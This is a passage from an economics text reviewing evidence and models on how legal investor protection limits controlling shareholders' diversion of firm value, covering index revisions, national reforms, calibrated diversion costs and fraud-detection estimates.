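The 1998 paper *Law and finance* introduced the index, and more than a hundred published studies then used it. In *'Law and Finance' Revisited*, Spamann (2008) collected the legal data again for 46 countries. He sent questionnaires to local lawyers, checked their answers against the laws and wrote 15 pages of rules for scoring each answer. The original researchers had worked mainly from secondary sources, such as accounting firms' guides to doing business abroad, and had not consulted lawyers.

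Spamann corrected the scores of 33 of the 46 countries. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.53. The United States fell from 5, the highest score in the sample, to 2, the lowest.

Many of the errors came from treating similar laws differently. One of the six points was for cumulative voting, which lets a minority put all its votes behind one candidate for the board. Finnish law and the law of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, both allowed companies to adopt cumulative voting but didn't provide it by default, yet only the United States received the point. Austria and Germany had almost identical rules giving existing shareholders the first right to buy new shares, but only Austria received the point for this right. Another point was for a minority's right either to challenge major decisions in court or to sell its shares back to the company.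 Spamann found such a right in 44 of the 46 countries, while the original index recorded it in 24.

On balance, the errors favoured common-law countries, many of which have large stock markets. This did more harm than careless errors usually do, which is to make a real relationship harder to see. After Spamann corrected the errors in *The Antidirector Rights Index Revisited* (2010), common-law countries no longer had significantly higher scores than civil-law countries. The index no longer predicted the size of stock markets or how widely shareholders hold companies, and it had no relationship with how far currencies fell in the Asian crisis. But countries with stronger investor rights still moved capital towards growing industries more efficiently.

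Spamann didn't rerun the regressions for Tobin's q, so H1 may still hold with the corrected index, but the earlier estimate of the index's effect is no longer reliable. The comparison between common-law and civil-law countries doesn't use the index, so the errors can't have affected its results. They do affect how to interpret those results, because the main reason to treat common law as a measure of shareholder protection was that common-law countries scored higher on the original index.

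Johnson and colleagues also used a second measure in studying the crisis, a survey of corporate governance from the spring of 1998. Both they and Spamann note that the crisis may already have influenced the answers. People who have just watched a stock market collapse are likely to think worse of the companies listed on it.

### What the law does about one transaction

Three of the economists behind the original index answered its critics in *The Law and Economics of Self-Dealing* (2008), written with Simeon Djankov. They revised the old index for 72 countries and built a new one that deals directly with diversion. The new index starts from a hypothetical transaction. Mr James owns 60 percent of a listed food company, Buyer, and 90 percent of a hardware chain, Seller, which has some idle trucks. He proposes that Buyer purchase the trucks for cash worth 10 percent of Buyer's assets. If Buyer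 overpays by $100, Mr James loses $60 on his shares in Buyer and gains $90 on his shares in Seller, for a net gain of $30.

Djankov and his co-authors asked law firms in each country what legal obstacles Mr James would face. A country scores higher if shareholders without an interest in the deal have to approve it, if Mr James and Buyer have to disclose more about it, and if minority shareholders can more easily sue and obtain evidence afterwards. In Britain, an independent expert reviews the deal and the other shareholders vote on it. In Italy, the disinterested directors approve it, although they owe their seats to Mr James. Common-law countries average 0.58 out of 1 on controls that apply before the deal, and civil-law countries average 0.27.

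Djankov and colleagues found that a half-point increase in the whole index goes with a stock market larger by about 42 percent of national income and a control premium about 9 percentage points lower. The control premium is what a buyer pays for a controlling block of shares above their market price. It relates more directly to the theory than market size does, because buyers should pay more for control if it lets them divert more. However, the paper doesn't test the effect on Tobin's q, so it supports the idea behind H1 without testing H1 itself.

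Spamann accepts that the new index predicts the size of stock markets, but he objects to the revised version of the old one. Under its rules, a country loses a point if its law expressly allows companies to block trading in shares before a meeting, but keeps the point if the law allows the same thing by leaving companies free to write their own rules. A country's score therefore depends on how its legislature words the permission, even though shareholders are equally exposed either way. This matters because much of the restored advantage of common-law countries on the old index comes from changes of this kind. The objection doesn't apply to the new index, which is based on different questions.

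The paper also has a result that fits the models with fines poorly. The fines and prison terms that a country could impose on Mr James were unrelated to the size of its stock market, and the control premium was, if anything, higher where penalties were heavier. But Djankov and colleagues could measure only the penalties set by law, not how often courts imposed them.

Mr James also makes every disclosure the law requires, so the index measures how costly the law makes open diversion, not how hard diversion is to hide. A country could score well because its shareholders vote on every declared conflict of interest, even though a controller who concealed his ownership of Seller would never face that vote.

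### Does the law come first?

Even a perfect index would leave the direction of cause uncertain, because valuable stock markets could lead to good laws. Where many people own shares, they have a reason to demand laws that protect them and enough votes to get them. Spamann mentions this possibility for the self-dealing index. Britain gives it some support, since dispersed ownership came before strong legal protection there.

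Legal origin offers a partial answer. Most countries acquired common or civil law long before they had modern stock markets, often through conquest, so today's share prices can't have determined their legal origin. Djankov and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of the self-dealing index on stock markets using only the part of the index that legal origin predicts. The estimated effect on market size of moving from the bottom of the index to the top rose from 84 to 144 percent of national income.

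This method would settle the question only if legal origin influenced stock markets through self-dealing rules alone, and Djankov and colleagues say it may not. Common-law countries also tend to have different rules on selling new securities, and either difference could raise share prices. The method can rule out the idea that high share prices produced common law, but it can't show which part of the common-law tradition matters.

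The evidence on stakes has a similar problem. A founder who expects his company to do well has a reason to keep more of it. Investors who share his optimism will pay a high price for the rest, so large stakes will go with high values even if no controller diverts anything. La Porta and colleagues compared each controller's stake with the average in his own country. This removes differences between countries, and the effect of the stake remained significant at about the 10 percent level. But the comparison doesn't account for the founder's better knowledge of his own company. The crisis studies are more persuasive on this point, because few founders chose their stakes in expectation of the crash.

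### When one country changes its rules

A change of law inside one country avoids many of these comparisons, because the cost of diversion changes while the courts, the culture and most of the companies stay the same.

Russia's attempt to collect more tax after 2000 is one example. Desai, Dyck and Zingales (2007), in *Theft and Taxes*, observe that a profits tax makes the state something like a minority shareholder, because it receives a fraction of the company's reported profit. A controller who hides profit therefore takes from both the state and the outside shareholders. If the tax authorities make hiding harder, outside shareholders may gain even though the company pays more tax.

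This can happen in the quadratic model. Suppose reported profit bears a 25 percent tax and diverted profit escapes it. The founder with a 40 percent stake now keeps only 30 cents of each dollar he leaves in the company, so he stops diverting when the marginal cost reaches 0.7 instead of 0.6. The table assumes that profit is $1 million and that stricter tax enforcement raises k from 2 to 4.

| Tax enforcement | Founder diverts | Tax paid | Outside shareholders receive |
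|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (k = 2) | $350,000 | $162,500 | $292,500 |
| Strict (k = 4) | $175,000 | $206,000 | $371,000 |

The state and the outside shareholders both gain, and the founder loses about $61,000. A higher tax rate, by contrast, increases diversion. If the rate rises from 25 to 35 percent under weak enforcement, the founder diverts $370,000, because profit left in the company is worth less to him.

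Vladimir Putin's government pressed Russian companies, especially in oil and other natural resources, to pay more of the tax they owed. Desai, Dyck and Zingales found that share values rose at the companies most exposed to the change and that the premium on voting shares fell. A heavier tax burden alone should have lowered share values, so the rise is hard to explain unless investors expected less diversion. This is stronger support for H1 than a comparison between countries, although oil prices also rose and the government became more stable during the same period. The later case of Yukos limits the argument, because the state used tax claims to break up the oil company, and its outside shareholders lost almost everything along with the controlling owners.

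South Korea made a more direct change in July 2025, when its parliament amended the Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company. Under the old wording, a merger between two companies in the same family group could favour the one in which the family held more shares. The other company's directors could defend the merger by showing that the company itself had lost nothing, even if its minority shareholders had. A second amendment in August required large listed companies to allow cumulative voting. In the model, these changes raise k, so share prices should rise most in companies where the controlling family has many votes and a small cash-flow stake.

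The steep rise in Korean share prices in 2025 doesn't measure the law's effect. Demand for memory chips also rose that year, and two companies that make them, Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix, are a large part of the Korean market. The duty also applies to all Korean companies at once, so there are no exempt Korean companies to compare them with. An event study, which measures how prices move when news of a law arrives, would have to compare companies more and less exposed to diversion. It would also have to date the news, which is hard because investors had debated the change for months before parliament voted.

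An earlier Korean reform is easier to study. Rules that took effect in 2001 required companies with assets above two trillion won, then about $2 billion, to fill at least half their board seats with outside directors, but exempted mid-sized companies. The large companies' market values rose relative to those of the mid-sized ones, which suggests that the rule caused the increase. But outside directors may also improve a company's strategy, so some of the gain may be unrelated to diversion.

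Delaware moved in the opposite direction in March 2025, when it passed SB 21. Before then, a controlling shareholder who wanted to protect a deal with his own company from close court review generally needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Now either approval is enough for most deals, though he still needs both to take the company private. Under the new law, a shareholder with less than a third of the votes also doesn't count as a controlling shareholder. In the model, these changes lower k, so H1 predicts lower share prices in companies with a controller, especially if the controller has a small cash-flow stake.

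Delaware offers better comparisons than Korea because many American companies have no controlling shareholder and many others are incorporated in another state. But the change is recent, and its effect is hard to isolate even with these comparisons. The legislature passed the bill in about five weeks, while tariff news was also moving American share prices. Some controllers had already moved their companies to Texas or Nevada, or threatened to, because they thought Delaware's courts were too strict. Investors in those companies would have compared the new law with the weaker protection they expected after a move, so a steady or rising share price would not show that they thought the law harmless.

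## How large are the costs of diversion and the chances of detection?

Share prices can show that investors expect some diversion without showing how costly it is for the controller. The examples so far used a k of 2 or 4 and a fine of 4s² because they are easy to work with. Economists can't observe k in a real firm or count the diversions that were never discovered. They have inferred k from what controllers do, assuming that controllers choose as the models describe. The best-known estimate of p, which concerns corporate fraud in general, comes from a chance event that put hundreds of American companies under close scrutiny at once.

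### What ownership and investment reveal

Himmelberg, Hubbard and Love (2002), in *Investor Protection, Ownership, and the Cost of Capital*, start from the premise that a founder has to keep a larger stake in his company where the law is weak. This ties up his savings in one company, so he wants a higher return for bearing the risk. If diversified investors would accept 8 percent on a new machine but the founder wants 12, the firm won't buy a machine that returns 10 percent. Weak protection should therefore raise the return that firms earn on the last dollar they invest. In data on firms from 38 countries, they found larger insider stakes where protection was weaker, and higher returns on capital where insiders held more.

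Their method measures a cost of weak protection that a model with a risk-neutral founder leaves out. To work back from returns to k, though, we would need to know how much founders dislike risk and how much of their wealth is in the firm. Returns on new investment may also be high in countries with weak law because banks work badly there and capital is scarce. Holderness later found no reliable link between legal protection and ownership, and that link is the first step of the argument.

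### Fitting the cost function to Korea

*Agency Conflicts, Investment, and Asset Pricing* (Albuquerque and Wang, 2011) assigns a numerical value to k. It uses the quadratic cost function ½ks², where s is the diverted share of the firm's output, so the controller again chooses s = (1 − α)/k. He also decides how much the firm reinvests, and he invests more than outside shareholders would like because a bigger firm gives him more to divert.

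They took some numbers from other studies, such as investors' aversion to risk and the share of the stock market held by controlling owners, which serves as α. They then chose values for k, productivity, and the riskiness of investment so that the model reproduced three facts about each country: the real interest rate, the variability of output growth, and the value of private benefits of control (what control is worth to the controller beyond his dividends).

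| | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's stake (α) | 39% | 8% |
| Real interest rate | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| Standard deviation of output growth | 3.8% | 2% |
| Private benefits, relative to firm value | 8.6% | 0.2% |
| Fitted k | 28 | 2,325 |
| Output diverted | 2.14% | 0.04% |
| Rise in share prices under perfect protection | 22% | 2.5% |

The size of k depends on what s is a share of. A k of 28 is much larger than the values in the earlier examples partly because here s is a share of the firm's whole output, most of which the firm reinvests. With the fitted numbers for Korea, the firm reinvests about $81 of every $100 of output, the controller diverts $2 and shareholders receive $17 in dividends. The controller therefore takes about 11 percent of the money that isn't reinvested. If we define s as a share of that money, as in the earlier sections, the equivalent k is about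 5.5.

The same figures show how diverting 2 percent of output can depress share prices so much. Under perfect protection, dividends would rise 17 percent, from $17.20 to $20.20 per $100 of output. About $2.10 of the increase would be money the controller no longer diverts, and the rest would come from lower investment. Most of the rest of the rise in share prices would come from lower interest rates. Outside shareholders would be willing to give up only 11 percent of their capital for perfect protection, because the higher dividends would grow more slowly.

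The 22 percent gain in share prices follows largely from the private benefits used to fit the model. Albuquerque and Wang derive an approximation in which the gain almost equals private benefits divided by the controller's stake. For Korea, that is 8.6 percent of firm value divided by 39 percent, or 22 percent. The welfare costs hardly moved when they changed the assumptions about risk aversion, patience and depreciation, but they refitted the model to the same private benefits each time. If private benefits were really 4.3 percent, the gain would be about 11 percent.

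The result is just as sensitive to α, the controller's share of dividends. The 8 percent for the United States is an average over the whole stock market, including companies with no controller. In La Porta and colleagues' sample of firms with a large shareholder, the average American controller had a right to 20 percent. Using that figure would cut the American gain from 2.5 percent to about 1 percent.

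We also can't tell from the calibration whether the cost function is quadratic. One figure for private benefits per country fixes k once we assume the shape, but many other curves would fit that figure equally well. Albuquerque and Wang tested two predictions of their model in 40 countries, but both concern the link between investment and volatility, so the tests aren't evidence about the cost of diversion.

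### What a dollar of private benefit costs

Albuquerque and Schroth (2008), in *Determinants of Private Benefits of Control*, studied 120 sales of controlling blocks in American companies between 1990 and 2006. The blocks ranged from 10 to 50 percent of the shares and averaged 30 percent. They used the price of the block and the movement of the share price around the sale to infer how much the controllers were diverting. They estimate that private benefits are worth 2 to 4 percent of the company's equity, and that each dollar of private benefits costs shareholders about two dollars of equity value.

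If that is right, half of what the firm loses is a transfer to the controller and half is deadweight loss. Suppose the controller has a 30 percent stake and the firm loses $2. The outside shareholders lose $1.40 and the controller loses 60 cents on his own shares. He receives $1 in private benefits, which leaves him 40 cents ahead. If the diversion ended, the outside shareholders would gain $1.40, but the economy as a whole would gain only $1. If private benefits were 2 to 4 percent of equity, the deadweight loss would be the same size.

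But the two-for-one ratio comes mostly from the assumed cost function. Albuquerque and Schroth assume that a controller who diverts a share s of the firm's value receives 2θ√s, where θ here stands for his ability to extract private benefits. He stops when the next dollar he takes from the firm gives him only α dollars, which happens at s = (θ/α)². Dividing what the firm loses by what he receives gives

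1/(2α).

His ability has dropped out. A more capable controller diverts more, but he wastes the same fraction of it, so the ratio depends only on the size of his block. It is exactly 2 for a 25 percent block. (For a 30 percent block the paper prints a cost of $2.67, but its formula gives $1.67.)

The quadratic function also makes the ratio depend only on the stake, but the formula is 2/(1 + α). The table shows how much the firm loses for each dollar the controller receives.

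| Stake (α) | Square-root function | Quadratic function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.00 | $1.82 |
| 25% | $2.00 | $1.60 |
| 30% | $1.67 | $1.54 |
| 40% | $1.25 | $1.43 |

The two functions give different results because the stopping rule fixes only the waste on the last dollar, which is 70 cents for a controller with a 30 percent stake. The waste on the earlier dollars depends on how fast the marginal cost rose to that point, which cannot be inferred from his stake. In the earlier example with a cost of s¹⁰⁰/100, the founder took almost everything, yet the firm lost barely more than a dollar for each dollar he received. Outside shareholders can therefore lose a lot even when the ratio of the firm's loss to the controller's gain is low.

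The square-root function also implies, oddly, that the first few dollars a controller diverts are worth more to him than to the firm. This might be true of a buyer who can combine the firm's business with his own, but not of someone who simply takes cash. Albuquerque and Schroth tested the square root against functions with a higher exponent, which would mean more waste, and could not reject it, but the test is weak because it uses only 120 sales. They excluded lower exponents in advance because those would allow diversion to waste nothing in some firms, so the estimate can't show that diversion is wasteful.

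Albuquerque and Schroth's model explains between 8 and 15 percent of the variation in the premium that buyers paid over the market price. It also needs a constant of 20 to 25 percent of the block's value, which is at least as large as the average premium of 19.6 percent. They interpret the constant as overpayment by buyers, but acknowledge that it could reflect benefits the model omits, such as prestige. In that case, control is worth more than they estimate. The published version, *Quantifying private benefits of control from a structural model of block trades* (2010), again reports large private benefits and deadweight losses.

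The estimates also conflict with the American calibration, in which private benefits were 0.2 percent of firm value, at most a tenth of what Albuquerque and Schroth found. Part of the difference may come from the companies in their sample, which were about a third of the average size for American listed firms and had all just changed hands. Private benefits also varied so widely among these firms that a single k for the whole country describes very few of them. Half of the buyers had private benefits below 1 percent of the firm's value, while a few had as much as 10 percent.

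### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

To measure p, we need to know how many frauds go undetected. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated this from the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, all of Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor. The new auditors had good reason to look for old problems, and so did journalists and the short sellers who profit when a share price falls.

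Dyck and his co-authors counted frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies. Suppose frauds came to light at 6 percent of the former clients and 2 percent of the others. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among the former clients, then 6 percent of the other companies had committed fraud too. Only a third of them were caught. In general,

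p = (rate of exposed fraud at other companies) / (rate at former Andersen clients).

They used four measures of misconduct:

| Measure | Cases | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 |
| Accounting restatements, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 |
| Securities fraud class actions | 63 | 0.47 |
| Enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission | 59 | 0.52 |

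Dyck and colleagues' preferred estimate of the detection rate is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two rows, because new auditors were most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. An earlier draft, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2014), put the rate at one quarter. Using the published figure, they estimate that in an average year 10 percent of large public companies commit securities fraud and 41 percent misreport their accounts in some way.

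The estimate would be too low if Andersen's clients had been more dishonest than other companies to begin with. Dyck and colleagues checked eight measures of fraud and manipulation from 1998 to 2000 and found no sign of this. They also found that the same two groups of companies had similar rates of exposed fraud in 2004–06, after the scrutiny had faded. This also makes it less likely that the scrutiny merely exposed frauds a little earlier, since the former Andersen clients should then have had fewer left to find.

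Other errors would make the estimate too high. The new auditors surely missed some frauds. If they and everyone else found only 80 percent of them, the true p is about 0.26. Enron also made investors more suspicious of companies that had never used Andersen, which would have raised the detection rate among them above normal. Dyck and colleagues therefore treat 0.33 as an upper bound. But a nervous new auditor might demand a restatement where the old accounts were merely debatable. Some of the extra cases would not be hidden misconduct, and the true p could be higher than 0.33.

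Detection also seems to depend on who stands to gain from finding fraud. The estimated p for securities class actions was 0.29 among smaller companies and 0.47 among large ones. Dyck and colleagues attribute the difference to lawyers having less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

### From fraud to diversion

The Andersen estimate differs from the p in the models, which is the chance of both discovery and punishment. Most of the cases involve misleading investors, often by overstating profits, which an executive can do without taking anything from the company. One class action concerned the auction house Sotheby's, which had failed to tell shareholders that its revenue depended on price-fixing. A controller who discloses his self-dealing, as Mr James does in the example of the trucks, would not appear in the data. Discovery also doesn't ensure a penalty. A company can restate its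 accounts without anyone paying a fine, and the class actions ended in settlements, so nobody proved intent.

The frauds also took place before 2002, in a country where many companies have no controlling shareholder. Congress has since tightened the rules on auditing, and auditors have begun to use AI tools.

To calculate k, we need to know the size of the fine as well as p. With the earlier fine of 4s², a founder with a 40 percent stake would divert 15 percent of revenue if p is one-third, and between 9 and 24 percent across the confidence interval for p. Doubling the fine would halve the share diverted in each case.

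An average detection rate is also a poor guide to any particular controller's chance of getting caught. Suppose half of all diverters are clumsy and have a 64 percent chance of getting caught, while the other half are skilful and have a 2 percent chance. The average is 33 percent. With the same stake and the same fine, a clumsy founder would divert about 4 percent of revenue, while a skilful one would divert all of it.

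## What do the models predict if concealment costs almost nothing?

The skilful founder in the last example had only a 2 percent chance of getting caught, which is close to the extreme case where diversion costs the controller almost nothing. La Porta and colleagues mention this case only briefly, noting that k is low and the cost of diversion is close to zero if the law allows almost outright theft. The figures below are new calculations using the published formulas, not results from the papers.

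The models make different predictions. The table shows how much of $1 million the founder takes if diversion costs nothing, first with his usual 40 percent stake and then with 80 percent.

| Model | Taken at a 40% stake | Taken at an 80% stake |
|---|---|---|
| Rising cost of diversion | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Fines | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Legal cap of 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Legal cap equal to half his stake | $200,000 | $400,000 |
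| Theft before the firm invests, R = 1.5 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

In the models where outside shareholders still get something, they do so because a court can make the founder pay out part of the money or because he earns more by leaving it in the firm. Doubling his stake makes no difference in three of the models, doubles the theft in a fourth, and ends it in a fifth.

### Full diversion before the cost reaches zero

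In the quadratic model, the controller diverts (1 − α)/k of the profit, so he takes all of it once k falls to 1 − α, even though diversion is still expensive at that point. The next table assumes a 30 percent stake and $1 million of profit.

| k | Diverted | Wasted | Controller ends up with | Outside shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $350,000 | $122,500 | $422,500 | $455,000 |
| 1 | $700,000 | $245,000 | $545,000 | $210,000 |
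| 0.7 | $1,000,000 | $350,000 | $650,000 | $0 |
| 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $50,000 | $950,000 | $0 |

As k falls to 0.7, any given amount becomes cheaper to divert, but the controller diverts so much more that the total waste grows. At 0.7 he already takes everything, so lowering k further only reduces the waste. He gains half of the $700,000 that outsiders lose at k = 0.7, and $650,000 of it at k = 0.1. As k approaches zero, the loss becomes a pure transfer from the outsiders to him.

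Outsiders receive nothing until k passes 0.7, so improving the law slightly doesn't help them if k starts out very low. Doubling k from 0.1 to 0.2 only makes the controller waste another $50,000. H1, the prediction that better protection raises Tobin's q, therefore fails below that threshold. H3 fails as well, because good investment opportunities don't make a share valuable if the controller takes all the proceeds.

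A large enough stake would still restrain the controlling shareholder. Diversion stays at or below a share s if his stake is at least 1 − ks. Limiting diversion to 20 percent therefore requires a stake of 60 percent at k = 2, 80 percent at k = 1 and 98 percent at k = 0.1. At k = 0.1, raising his stake from 30 to 90 percent leaves diversion at 100 percent. Raising it from 90 to 98 percent cuts diversion to 20 percent, but outsiders then own only 2 percent of the company.

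The controlling shareholder takes everything once diverting the last dollar costs him less than 1 − α, so the point at which he does this depends on the cost function. With the marginal cost ks/(1 − s), which reversed H4 earlier, the last dollar always costs more than that, and even at k = 0.01 he stops at 98.6 percent. Shleifer and Wolfenzon note that their results also hold for a more general cost of diversion, equal to a number for investor protection times a fixed function of the amount taken. As that number shrinks to zero, so does the cost of diverting each dollar, and diversion approaches 100 percent whatever the shape of the function.

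### Is a pure transfer harmless?

Even diversion that wastes nothing may do harm beyond moving money from one owner to another. *Managerial Value Diversion and Shareholder Wealth* argues that it can weaken managers' incentive to make the company more valuable, because many kinds of pay provide that incentive and diversion can replace them. The paper is responding to a common view in law and economics that diversion doesn't hurt shareholders, because managers who can divert value accept less pay. Its argument is strongest for a manager who can take about the same amount in good years and bad. It is weaker for the controller with k = 0.1, who keeps 95 cents of every extra dollar of profit and so has almost as much reason to increase profit as a sole owner.

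If diversion wastes nothing, outsiders also can't gain by paying the controller to stop. Burkart and Panunzi point out that shareholders then have to pay the manager a dollar for each dollar he leaves alone. At k = 0.7, the controller ends up with $650,000 and wastes $350,000. If he accepted a $400,000 bonus to divert nothing, he would have $700,000 including his dividends, and the outsiders would have $300,000 instead of nothing. At k = 0.1, he would want at least $950,000 in total, which leaves them $50,000 at most.

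A larger loss comes from investments that never happen. Suppose two people have $1 million each. One has a project that returns 20 percent, and the other has one that returns 2 percent. If the second person could safely buy shares in the first project, their combined $2 million would earn $400,000. If she expects the first person to take everything, they invest separately and earn $220,000, which is $180,000 less even though nobody has stolen anything.

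Shleifer and Wolfenzon get the same result for a whole economy. With better protection, more of the country's savings go to its most productive firms. They offer this as a partial answer to a puzzle the economist Robert Lucas raised. He calculated that in a standard model, an extra unit of capital would produce 58 times as much in India as in the United States, yet little capital moves from rich countries to poor ones. In Shleifer and Wolfenzon's account, capital stays away because controlling shareholders in poor countries would take too much of it.

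### What the founder can promise when he is unlikely to get caught

In the model with fines, a low chance of getting caught (p) limits how much the founder can raise. The pledgeable share is the largest part of future revenue that he can credibly promise to outsiders. It is limited because he diverts more as he sells more shares. The next table uses the earlier fine of 4s², and its last column gives the expected receipts of outsiders who already own 60 percent of the company.

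| Chance of getting caught | Pledgeable share of revenue | Shares he sells to reach it | Owners of 60% expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 100% | 58% of revenue |
| 10% | 25% | 49% | 24% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.06% |

When p is small, the pledgeable share is about twice p. In the last two rows, a founder with a 40 percent stake diverts everything, so outsiders with 60 percent get only their part of what the authorities recover. On average, that is 60 percent of revenue multiplied by the chance that the authorities catch him. If he can put the money where no court can reach it, the outsiders get nothing.

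The founder who has $1 million of his own and a project that returns 20 percent could raise $2.4 million from outsiders when p was 25 percent. When p is 1 percent, he does best by selling about 1 percent of the cash flow for $12,000. This adds $1,400 to his profit, so a listing fee of $2,000 would keep him from selling any shares.

Outside finance disappears even if nobody ever discovers a theft. Investors in the model know how low p is and that the founder would gain from diversion, so they expect him to take everything and won't pay for the shares. If they didn't know how well he could hide diversion, they would keep buying and lose their money.

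Existing shareholders can't protect themselves by refusing to buy. Suppose they paid for 60 percent of the company when p was 25 percent and expected to receive half of its revenue. If the founder then finds a way to cut p to 1 percent, they can expect only 0.6 percent of revenue, and he gets the difference.

As p falls, the fines needed to limit diversion become very large. Suppose fines still rise with the square of the amount taken. To limit a founder with a 40 percent stake to taking $100,000 of his $1 million revenue, the fine for taking that amount would have to be about $3 million if p is 1 percent and $30 million if p is 0.1 percent. If p is zero, no fine has any effect.

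### A cap that doesn't depend on finding the theft

In Burkart and Panunzi's model, the law caps how much anyone can divert, and diverting up to the cap is already free. Better concealment therefore changes nothing as long as the cap holds. If the cap is 50 percent, the founder takes $500,000 out of $1 million and pays the rest as dividends. Outsiders who own 60 percent of the shares receive $300,000 of those dividends.

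His stake doesn't matter either, unless he owns the whole company. With no rising cost to stop him partway, he takes the legal maximum.

But a court has to be able to enforce the cap. Burkart and Panunzi say their cap amounts to making part of the proceeds verifiable, meaning shareholders can prove in court that the money existed. A rule that the firm must pay out half of its reported profit wouldn't do this, because a founder who can hide diversion can report no profit.

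A court might instead base the payment on something the founder can't easily falsify. Suppose customers confirm that they received 10,000 machine parts, and the law or the company's charter entitles shareholders to $50 for each part. The founder then owes them $500,000 wherever the rest of the money went. But if the price of steel rises and the company really earns only $300,000, it can't pay. Shareholders would have to set the payment low enough for the company to afford in most bad years, and the founder could take everything above it in good ones.

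Burkart and Panunzi treat a weak law and a strong law that courts fail to enforce the same way, because both loosen the cap. So we can't use their model to predict whether a cap would still hold if concealment became much easier. That depends on whether the court learns how much is due without relying on the founder's accounts.

In the model of Basak and colleagues, the cap loosens as the controller buys more shares. With a cap of half his stake and a k of 2, a larger stake began to protect outsiders once he owned 50 percent. If k is 0.1, diversion keeps rising until he owns 95 percent. Under these assumptions, when diversion costs almost nothing, the opposite of H2 holds for nearly every company, and each outside share is worth more when the controller's stake is small.

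### A return he can earn only inside the firm

The remaining exception is the model of Johnson and colleagues, where the founder takes money before the firm invests it and a dollar left in the firm is worth αR to him. If theft costs him nothing, a dollar he takes is worth a dollar, so he takes everything if αR is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1.

This requires a very good project or a very large stake. R has to exceed 2.5 for a founder with a 40 percent stake, but only 1.25 for one with 80 percent. At 20 percent a year, money takes about five years to grow two and a half times. Friedman and colleagues rule this out in their main model by assuming that R is never above 1/α, but they suggest in a footnote that an economic boom could stop theft altogether in emerging markets, where controllers often have large stakes.

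Free theft makes the outsiders' income far more sensitive to the firm's prospects. Suppose the founder has an 80 percent stake and the firm has retained earnings of 100. He takes nothing at R = 1.3, so the outsiders receive 26, but at R = 1.2 he takes everything and they receive nothing. If theft were costly, the amount he takes would rise only gradually as R fell.

The falls and rebounds that Bae and colleagues found in Asian firms don't show that any controller switched between taking nothing and taking everything. Those controllers presumably still faced some costs.

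The exception also requires that the founder can't invest the stolen money elsewhere at a gross return, Rₒ, higher than αR. With an 80 percent stake and R = 1.5, a dollar left in the firm is worth $1.20 to him, so he steals if he can earn more than 1.2 elsewhere, even if that is less than the firm earns. The exception therefore applies mainly to opportunities he can't take with him, such as a mine, a licence or a factory with established customers.

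The controlling shareholder must also be unable to take the proceeds later. Otherwise he would let the money grow inside the firm and then take all of it.

The model of Larraín and Tapia, in which outsiders invest only as much as the controller has reason to repay, gives a similar result. Even if the founder with $1 million could steal all the capital, outsiders could safely invest another $250,000. At R = 1.2, the combined $1.25 million grows to $1.5 million. After repaying the outsiders, he has $1.25 million, the same amount he could have stolen. But if stolen money also earned 20 percent, he would get $1.5 million by stealing, and nobody would invest.

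A founder who will need outside money again may hold back for fear of losing it, which the next section covers.

### If hiding is free but the transfers still waste money

So far, all parts of the cost of diversion have fallen together. Suppose instead that k starts at 2, and perfect concealment removes only the part that comes from hiding and expected penalties, leaving the waste in the transfers. The next table shows what happens to a controller with a 30 percent stake, depending on how much of k comes from waste. The last column gives the largest share of profit that a founder selling new shares could promise to outsiders.

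| k left after hiding becomes free | Diverted | Wasted | Owners of the other 70% receive | Pledgeable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (all of it was waste) | 35% | 12% | 46% | 50% |
| 1 (half was waste) | 70% | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.5 (a quarter was waste) | 100% | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 0 (none was waste) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The biggest change is that the founder can still raise money from outsiders. If waste alone keeps k at 1, he can promise them a quarter of the profit, even though nobody can ever catch him. His stake also matters again, because he bears part of each loss. In the second row, raising it from 30 to 50 percent would cut diversion from 70 to 50 percent. Fines still have no effect, so a reform would help only if it made the transfers more wasteful.

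The outcome therefore depends on how much of k comes from waste and how much from other costs, which the estimates of k don't measure. For Korea, Albuquerque and Wang's fitted figures correspond to a k of about 5.5 for a controller with a 39 percent stake. He would take everything once k fell below 0.61. If at least a ninth of the 5.5 came from waste that better hiding couldn't remove, he would stop short of full diversion, provided the cost function is quadratic.

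The waste also has to rise with the amount taken, because a constant loss on each dollar would make the founder take everything or nothing. It's unclear how much waste would remain, since a founder who can hide anything can take cash. Any remaining waste would have to come from selling the firm's other assets. Suppose the machine-parts company has $300,000 in cash, $300,000 of finished parts that would lose a fifth of their value in a quick sale, and $400,000 of specialised tools that would lose 70 percent. A founder with a 40 percent stake gains from taking an asset only if less than 60 cents of each dollar is wasted, so he takes the cash and the parts but leaves the tools.

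The outsiders now own 60 percent of a company with $400,000 of tools. Their stake is worth something if they can sell the tools or remove the founder. If he stays in control, the tools will make more parts, customers will pay cash for the parts, and he can take the cash without wasting any of it.

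## Can outside investors be paid when diversion cannot be detected?

In the one-period models, a founder who can hide diversion at no cost raises almost no money, because investors expect him to keep everything. Economists who study financial contracts start from nearly the same problem. They assume that only the founder knows what the firm has earned, and look for a contract that makes him pay investors anyway. Contracts that rely on audits, or on the expense of faking the accounts, fail when diversion cannot be detected and hiding it costs nothing. But a contract can still work if investors can take away something the founder wants to keep.

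### Paying for an audit

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied a person whose income others can see only through a costly audit. Before he knows his income, he and an investor agree which incomes will lead to an audit and how much he will pay in each case.

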